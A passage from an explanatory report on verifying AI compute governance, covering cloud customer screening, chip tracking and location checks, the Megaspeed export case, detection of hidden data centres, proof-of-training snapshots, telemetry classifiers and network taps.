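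Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job should not help much, because a customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. This is convincing for total compute but less so for traffic, since researchers have already trained small models of up to a billion parameters at separate sites with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist reply that even this much data would be noticeable for a frontier model, and that nobody has shown the technique working at that scale. They concede that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them afterwards. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring.

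Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not run it on real cloud records, so they have no measured rate of detection or false alarms. The fourth assumption may matter most, since no provider can add up jobs it cannot see. They say providers have only partly implemented the sharing this assumption requires, and they consider the main obstacle political, because such sharing would require the United States, the EU and China to cooperate. The first assumption also looks less safe than it did, given how many smaller companies in Southeast Asia now rent out advanced chips.

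Seferis and Fist also acknowledge that their method would not catch safeguard removal.

### Why most alarms would be false

Seferis and Fist would rather inspect too many customers than miss a dangerous run. That is reasonable if inspections are few, but most alarms are false when violators are rare. Running provenance tests on every online service has the same problem.

Suppose providers have 10,000 business customers, five of whom are secretly training models that they should have reported. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 violators and 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 innocent customers, so about 4% of the flagged customers would be violators. A provider that suspended every flagged account would cut off more than twenty lawful businesses for each violator.

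A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. The provider could ask flagged customers what they are running and compare their answers with what is known about their staff, products and ownership. If this check also catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags only 5% of innocent customers, about four violators and five innocent customers remain flagged.

| Procedure | Violators flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
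|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all 10,000 customers | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| A second check using different evidence | 4.1 | 5 | 45% |
| A second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 4.1 | 50 | 8% |
| One check on the 200 largest customers only | 4.5 | 2 | 70% |

The third row illustrates the risk of using similar checks. If the first detector mistook a weather simulation for training because of its traffic, another test based on traffic will probably make the same mistake. The last row assumes that all five violators are among the 200 largest customers, which is plausible for runs of 10^26 FLOP because few customers rent thousands of chips. Limiting the search to customers who could have broken the rule helps more here than the second check and costs nothing.

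Requiring two checks instead of one also lowers the chance of catching each violator from 90% to 81%, but this loss is small compared with sparing 95 businesses an investigation. Even after both checks, more than half of the customers still flagged are innocent, so the result justifies a formal request for records but not a penalty.

### Giving providers a reason to look

A provider loses money if it reports a profitable customer. Suppose it expects a $30 million profit from a $140 million training run and faces a $100 million fine for failing to report it. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of discovery is above 30%. Some of the largest providers have also invested in the developers they would have to monitor.

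Providers can deter cheating without inspecting every large job. If they inspected them all, hardly anyone would cheat and the inspections would come to seem pointless, but if they stopped, cheating would become profitable again. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and its usual solution is to inspect at random, just often enough to make cheating unprofitable. The company in the deterrence section broke even at a 10% chance of punishment. If checks catch 81% of violators, inspectors would have to examine that company about 12% of the time to reach 10%.

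A regulator can test providers too. Its staff could open an account through a company with hidden owners, ask for a thousand chips and see whether anyone asks questions. This would test the identity checks at little cost, but testing whether a provider notices a very large training run would mean paying for one.

### Privacy, trade secrets and moving abroad

Cloud customers have good reasons to dislike monitoring. Hospitals and banks put confidential data on rented servers because the provider promises not to look at it. *Compute Monitoring* also describes a constitutional problem in the United States. If a provider has no reason of its own to monitor customers, it may count as an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would then apply to it.

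Regulators can look for undisclosed training in providers' billing records, without anyone reading customers' data. Providers already need chip counts, hours and payment details for billing, and American courts have often given weaker protection to information that people share with another company. A regulator that uses only these records therefore has a stronger legal position than one that orders providers to install new sensors. It should also leave confidential computing alone, because a ban would expose the data of hospitals and banks just to learn slightly more about a few very large customers.

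Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the billing records are valuable to competitors and others. A competitor who learned that a developer had rented 30,000 chips until March could guess when the developer's next model would appear. A central register of such jobs would also attract foreign spies. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting under code numbers instead of company names. This helps, but there are so few customers of this size that an insider could often guess which company a number belonged to. Reporting only the largest jobs and deleting the records after a few years would limit the damage from a leak.

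Stricter checks could also drive customers to providers in other countries, and the country that imposed the checks would lose both the revenue and the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this has probably happened already. It says Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. The new American rule partly addresses this problem because it applies to the chips wherever they go, even when a foreign company builds them into its own servers. A customer therefore gains little by moving from an American provider to a Malaysian one that uses the same chips.

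Moving to different chips would work better. Alibaba and Huawei design their own, and every restriction on renting Nvidia chips gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese ones. Tencent's complaint suggests that they cannot switch quickly, but over several years the United States could lose a hard-to-replace source of information about Chinese training. That loss may be acceptable to a government that mainly wants to slow Chinese companies down, but it matters more to one that mainly wants to know what they are building.

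Developers of any nationality can also avoid cloud providers by buying chips and housing them in their own buildings. No provider then has a record of the training, so an authority has to find the chips or the building instead.

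## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

An authority looking for privately owned chips can follow each chip from the factory to its buyer, or it can search for buildings that might hold large numbers of them. Tracking works for sites of any size, but only if somebody recorded the chips' sales and movements. Searching for buildings doesn't require sales records, but it works well only for large sites.

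### Following chips from the factory

A registry could list every AI chip by serial number as it leaves the factory, then add each sale and the data centre that installs it. The narrow supply chain makes this practical. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

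Without a registry, researchers have to work out who owns AI chips from sales records and company reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the company that owns them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

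If those million chips were all as fast as an H100, they could do about 34 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once in 100 days. Most of them are probably doing ordinary work for companies too small to appear in the data, but sales records alone are not enough to rule out a large hidden cluster. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had located only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

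A registry that starts at TSMC would also miss chips from Chinese factories, including many of Huawei's.

### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be. To check where it actually is, a trusted server can send it a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

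A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delay.

An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious inspector would use 1,500 km as the maximum distance in this example.

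Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and an inspector measures how long they take to reply to a server in neighbouring Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply through fibre, or 25 by radio. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shanghai. A slow reply doesn't show that the chips are elsewhere, because network congestion can also cause delays. Checking places near a border requires more precision. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so an inspector would need a server in the city and a reply within about a millisecond.

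The inspector also has to know which chip sent a reply, so each chip can sign its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method.

Disconnected chips do not reply to the check, so the authority needs a right to visit when chips stop replying. The check also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Johor would pass it, which is why the American remote-access rule is based on who the customer is.

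### The Megaspeed case

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and found that restricted chips had reached China through research programmes, shell companies and countries in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of chips on these routes, or about 450 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers, so either trade records reveal only a small part of the smuggling or the authorities overestimate it.

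C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose case preceded the remote-access rule. These purchases are not proof of smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips.

Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to a former Megaspeed executive. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the machines to a Malaysian customer it did not name, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

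A location check might have exposed the servers in Shanghai, but it would not have flagged the chips in Johor, which were where their owner said they were. Gigabyte's records could identify the first buyer, but only after journalists had found the machines.

Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods covered by export controls.

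Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia had already ended its contract with Megaspeed in April and given the 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for nearly 50,000 H100s, to another customer. A site of this size could be found without satellite imagery because the landlord knew about it. It was harder to establish whether all the chips were still there and who was using them.

### New tracking by Nvidia, Malaysia and Congress

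At the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign cloud companies specialising in AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* explains that the software lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. Nvidia will also send people to check chips after delivery. The company had previously opposed building trackers into its chips, according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026).

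The software estimates locations partly from network delays, so its results are approximate. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide total, which also includes other companies' chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply. It could stop selling to them, which would worry a growing cloud company but not a shell company that has already received the only shipment it wanted.

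Malaysia plans to collect some of the same information by law. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026).

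Comparing a site's chip imports with its power use could help expose undeclared chips. A site that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw at least 10 megawatts when they are busy, so a steady reading of two megawatts would need an explanation. A high reading is less informative because other equipment also uses power, so total power use doesn't show how many AI chips a site has.

Malaysia's disclosure duty will cover only chips subject to US export controls, and the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry does not yet know which of the operators' customers are based in China. Some operators may not know either, because they rent space and power to customers who own the equipment. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects are running, so the government still has time to make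 customer checks a condition of opening the others.

The version of the US Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), who quotes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and claims no legal expertise, objects that operators could remove incriminating equipment before a periodic audit. The objection is fair, but the department could address it by making some visits unannounced.

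On 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion in the annual defence bill had done so the day before. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the Act becomes law in December, the requirement would apply by the end of 2027. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes for itself.

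### Looking for the buildings

If chips have disappeared from the records, investigators have to look for the buildings that house them. From above, a data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s, or other chips with the same total performance, draw about 10 megawatts, and nearly all of that becomes heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site drawing this much power needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of towers beside such a small building stands out, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

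The evidence for a 10-megawatt detection limit comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

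The 10-megawatt figure for 10,000 H100s implies 100 megawatts for 100,000, but other estimates put the total at about 130. The estimates differ mainly because of rounding and what each one includes. The chips alone draw 70 megawatts. Nvidia rates a standard server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 128 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, add network equipment and get about 150. On these fuller counts, a 10-megawatt site holds 7,000 to 8,000 H100s, so satellites can detect somewhat smaller clusters than the 10,000-chip figure suggests.

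Thermal images can show whether a suspicious building is giving off heat, which helps distinguish a working site from an empty one. But each pixel in the thermal images from Landsat-8, an American satellite, covers an area about 100 metres square, five times the size of the building described above. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 metres and could show individual parts of the roof. Neither satellite's images can show whether the heat comes from chips or from a foundry. Aircraft can take much more detailed pictures, but they need permission to fly over the site, and their pictures still show only the outside.

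Electricity records can help identify a data centre whatever the building looks like. An AI data centre tends to draw a steady load day and night, whereas an office uses much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. This 70% interval is probably too low, because data on Chinese and company-owned sites were incomplete, and companies have built many more data centres since. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Investigators need the power company's cooperation to get these records, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in them.

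The table compares three sizes of site. The training times assume H100s running at 40% utilisation.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Visible cooling | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
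| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The smaller a site is, the fewer distinctive features it has and the more places inspectors have to check. An inspection team that could visit 250 sites a year would need about five years to check 1,325 data centres and 120 years to check 30,000. The smallest sites could also be in buildings that nobody lists as data centres. Millions of American businesses have a power supply comparable to that of such a site, and visiting one million of them would take the team 4,000 years.

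Supplier records also help investigators find large data centres but not small ones. A company that orders ten megawatts' worth of transformers and chillers buys from specialised manufacturers and usually needs building permits, so investigators can check the manufacturers' records and the permits. They can learn nothing from an order for a few air-conditioning units.

A small site also has fewer potential informants, because it needs fewer builders, technicians and guards. In the earlier whistleblower example, the chance that anyone comes forward falls from 40% to 5% when five people know about the site instead of 50. But a single informant can reveal a site of any size, even one no satellite would find, so rewards and legal protection for informants would probably help more than better cameras in finding small sites.

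Inspectors can confirm suspicions raised by other methods. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count a site's chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. This needs no new technology and works at sites of any size, but inspectors need an address and the right to enter. Vibration sensors can help confirm that machinery is running at a suspected underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are useful for checking a lead but not for searching a country.

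Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could also hide larger sites, with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. As training becomes more efficient, the same job will fit into smaller sites, which satellites are more likely to miss.

### Data centres under the sea

Some people worry that a state could hide its chips on the seabed. Microsoft ran a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules near Hainan. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could secretly train a frontier model underwater, using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

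One study found that power and cooling would be manageable for a secret undersea data centre. Existing undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts it might need, and seawater cools very well. Repairs would be a much bigger problem. The servers in Microsoft's undersea capsule failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable ones on land, but the capsule contained no GPUs, and staff could not repair anything without raising it. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A wealthy state could install many spares and accept long delays, but only if it cared more about secrecy than efficiency.

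The site would be hard to find once it was running. Currents would usually dilute its heat enough to keep the surface temperature within its natural variation, except in calm, shallow water. Hydrophones could pick up the hum of its transformers, but only from within about 5 to 20 km, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so investigators would still need sonar images to identify the source.

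Construction of an underwater data centre would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables required. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the shipyards capable of building the capsules. Ships would also have to keep returning to the site for maintenance. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but less likely than underground ones or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. A searcher with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on sites on land.

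### Registering smaller clusters

Spreading a training run over many small sites weakens all the signals that investigators look for. The usual answer is to make owners register much smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, and the strictest would monitor clusters of about 16 H100s or more (two standard servers, or roughly half a million dollars' worth of chips). A cluster of that size would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP alone, so such a low limit makes sense only for catching many clusters that work together.

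Many universities, hospitals and start-ups would have to register. If all 20.2 million chips were in clusters of 16, the register would have about 1.3 million entries. The real number would be much lower, since large companies keep most of their chips in big data centres, but it would still be far more than inspectors could visit, so they would have to rely on location checks and random visits.

People who want to hide a cluster will not register it, but a duty to register would make having an unregistered cluster illegal. An investigator who found one would not have to prove what its owner was training. Sellers could also refuse to deliver chips without a registration number, so anyone avoiding the register would have to rely on smugglers or on chips already in circulation.

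Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to remain workable as the limit falls, even after searches for hidden sites stop working. That is a good reason to start registering new chips now, even if the law initially exempts small owners. Every year of untracked sales adds to the number of chips that investigators might later have to find.

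## Checking what declared chips are doing

The owner of a registered chip can still use it for undeclared training, and even an inspector on site may be unable to tell. The owner could show what the chip was used for by handing over its code, data and model weights, but those are its most valuable secrets. In an agreement between rival states, the inspector may also work for a government that wants to steal them. The inspector therefore needs evidence of what the chips did that doesn't reveal those secrets.

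*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of data centres that inspectors already know about into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work happened as the owner claims and obeyed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. The second task is needed because a company could document every declared job truthfully and still run a secret one.

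### Snapshots and proof of training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that much later work builds on. A model's weights at any moment result from all of its training so far, so a copy of them can serve as a fingerprint of the run that produced them.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. A large model spans many chips, so each copy, or snapshot, holds only a piece of it. The firmware also records a hash of the snapshot where the owner cannot change it.

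2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the training data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and full copies of the weights from regular points along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.

3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

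4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights. Inspectors test it by repeating a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. Each stretch should end at almost the same weights as the developer's saved copy, allowing for small differences between machines.

5. If the transcript passes, inspectors can work out from it how much compute the run used, what data went in, or whatever else the rule restricts.

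The repeated training runs on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connections. The developer's data go into the cluster, and only the test results come out.

The fourth step is the least secure. A developer might invent a transcript of a harmless run that appears to lead to the same weights, and researchers have already fooled early versions of the test. Shavit considers a reliable test an unsolved problem. Requiring developers to commit to their data and settings before a run starts would partly address this, because they cannot yet know which weights the firmware will save. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data don't exist in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2023, so this gap matters more.

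The design also needs chips with secure firmware, which many older chips lack. Even on a suitable chip, the firmware may be unable to distinguish a model's weights from the numbers in a climate simulation. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first, and inspectors could then verify only the rest.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors don't have to examine everything. Suppose an owner uses 1% of its chip-time for prohibited training. A random check has a 99% chance of landing on permitted work, so the chance that n checks find at least one breach is

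1 − 0.99^n

With 100 checks the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. The chance does not depend on how many chips the owner has, so 300 checks are as informative about a million chips as about ten thousand.

However, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and 1% of that is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Finding a breach of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks.

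The formula assumes that the pool includes all of the owner's chips, so registers, location checks and searches for hidden sites have to come first. It also assumes that the checks are independent and that the owner cannot predict them. An inspector who examines 300 chips on one afternoon learns only what they were doing that afternoon, and could miss prohibited training done at another time. Stored snapshots help because they let one visit cover the preceding weeks.

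The last assumption is that a check always detects a breach when it lands on one. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding the 1% breach, and reaching 95% takes about 600. False alarms are also a problem. If one check in a hundred fails for technical reasons, a company that has done nothing wrong will fail about three checks out of 300.

Shavit extends the formula to his snapshots. A year-long training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 of them, inspecting five chips a month is enough to catch the run with 90% probability. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP with the same probability takes 771 inspections a year. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, because an earlier snapshot could come from a run that stopped before exceeding the limit.

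Checking chips worldwide takes many more inspections. Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI's more recent count of 20.2 million chips would raise the estimate to about 470 inspectors if every chip were as fast as Shavit assumed. With that many chips, catching runs of 10^26 FLOP would take about 47 inspectors.

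### Recognising training from a chip's readings

Inspectors could also run a simpler check on whether a chip is training anything at all. Nvidia's chips already report telemetry such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. These readings reveal nothing about the data or the model, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip down.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much such readings reveal. They recorded nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the data-centre B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They then trained a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on how to classify the readings.

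The program correctly classified 98.2% of half-minute recordings as training or not training. On types of chip it had not been trained on, it was at least 99% accurate for undisguised work. This is possible partly because training uses more computation, and so more energy, per token than inference does.

The program wrongly flagged 3% of the recordings that contained no training. A chip that ran only inference all day would produce 2,880 half-minute recordings and, at that rate, 88 false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to look for a pattern lasting days and ignore single alarms.

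Uncooperative operators are harder to catch. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training jobs and then taught the detection program to recognise the disguises. The final version still recognised training 92% of the time on average when the kind of disguise was new to it. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied the program's inner workings, it recognised training between 43% and 87% of the time. Watching for longer may not help much, since a disguise that works once will probably work again.

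Disguised jobs that ran on several chips at once were much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better. That is encouraging because every large training run uses many chips. But the biggest test used only eight chips, and nobody has shown that the result holds for jobs that use thousands.

A more basic weakness is that the readings pass through software the operator controls. The operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work, and no improvement to the program would reveal this. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that protects the readings, signs them and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software. Operators of large data centres have no such hardware today.

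Inspectors could use their own sensor instead of relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for AI models not used to develop the classifier. Training was recognizable mostly by the distinctive electrical pattern that appears when the chip updates the weights.

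The researchers also recorded training under four kinds of disguise. They tested their classifier on each kind after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the kinds, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to 98% or more, but the researchers wrote the rule after seeing where the classifier failed, so it may do worse against a new disguise. The disguises also slowed the operator's training by 28% to 69%.

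This result weakens, but does not overturn, Scher and Thiergart's earlier judgement that it would be hard to distinguish training from inference using outside measurements. The experiment used a single chip, and it tested four ideas for deception from two researchers rather than the efforts of a state laboratory. Inspectors would also need access to the machines, and probably a permanent presence. The machines' owner has reason to object to this, because other researchers have used power and magnetic measurements to work out a model's structure and even its weights.

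Other work tries to check chips without trusting either the chips or the computers that control them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) measures a chip's timing and memory behavior, and presents these signals as a complement to other safeguards.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A hidden training run is of little use unless its results can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that pass through and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner keeps the data. Months later, the inspector can pick some of the hashes and demand the corresponding data. The owner cannot substitute other data because the hashes would not match.

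Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A simple glass splitter copies the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the owner sees what the inspector receives and can confirm that it contains no secrets. The device also cleans up parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as the precise timing of each packet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The paper describes a design and reports no tests of a working device.

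The hashes show that the data are genuine, but somebody still has to check that they came from permitted work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, describes how to do this by recomputation. The owner brings the selected data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. There, separate computers belonging to the owner, the inspector and a third party each run the declared model on the recorded question and check whether it gives the recorded answer. They release a verdict only if their results match. Cankaya hopes the whole system will cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

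If inspectors can recompute the outgoing traffic from declared models and inputs, there is little room in it for anything else. Cankaya thinks they could realistically keep the remaining hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry about 11 megabytes a day, as much text as twenty novels. The method is therefore much better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at stopping someone from using it there and sending out the answers.

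Even an honest recomputation may not match the original exactly, because chips round off numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result slightly. Cankaya argues that operators can get exact matches in inference by recording details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. One commenter on the draft replied that this would mean re-engineering everything a company runs, but later conceded the point for inference, though not for training, where each step depends on the one before. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

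Cryptography might one day replace the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, an owner can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data in it. One existing system takes about 13 minutes on one chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rules. The best current models are much larger. Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times the size to take ten times as much computation, but nobody has tested that.

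### What secure hardware would add

Several of these methods would work better if inspectors could trust the data a chip reports about itself. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or around a chip that record or limit what it does. Secure boot, for example, makes a chip run only approved control software, so the owner could not turn off snapshots or falsify telemetry. Confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from a cloud provider, could also let an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

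A chip could go further and sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. It could even refuse to run prohibited work, which would also deal with chips in hidden data centres. But whoever controlled the approvals could shut down another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

The security of current chips falls well short of this. According to Baker and colleagues, individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. Manufacturers often cannot fix a flaw in the silicon once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A rival government would also have to trust the companies that designed and made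 the chips. Hardware-enabled mechanisms therefore look more useful for a regulator supervising domestic companies, which have fewer means of attacking a chip, than for the United States and China supervising each other.

### Combining six layers

No single method here is reliable enough to check compliance with an agreement. Baker and colleagues group the options into six "layers", each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. The table compares them.

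| Layer | What it contributes | Readiness | Main cost | Trust it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of each job's code and data | Early versions exist, but attackers can probably break them | Possibly replacing millions of chips | Both sides must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Network taps | Records of data traffic to compare with declared jobs | Similar taps exist in other industries; secure AI versions need development | Devices on many cables; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment beside the chips | Little, if each side can check the other's devices |
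| Physical sensors plus recomputation | An estimate of total work and a test of declared jobs | Sensors are simple; the analysis is unfinished | Up to one sensor per chip, and a trusted cluster | The owner must believe that the sensors don't spy |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know about a breach | Could start soon | Low | Staff must believe that somebody will protect them |
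| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Could start soon | Low | The owner must believe that questions will stay within agreed limits |
| National intelligence | Information the owner did not choose to give | In use already | Agents and analysts, whom other work also needs | Other countries must take the agency's word |

Recomputing a declared job can confirm that it was genuine, but the data centre may also have run other jobs. Sensors can help reveal these by estimating the total amount of work done, though not what the work was. An inspector can then subtract the confirmed work from that total to see how much remains unexplained.

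The remainder is only as accurate as the estimate of the total. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the estimate could be wrong by 10%, the owner could hide 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP within the error, which is more than three times the EU threshold. Better sensors might narrow that margin, and so might an engineer who tells an inspector what the machines were doing. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see what their company has declared, so that they can recognise a false statement.

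Verification layers, like a cloud provider's checks, help most when they rely on different evidence. Three layers that would each catch a hidden run half the time would together catch it 87.5% of the time if they failed independently. One disguise might defeat both telemetry and a power probe, but it would not affect an employee's report.

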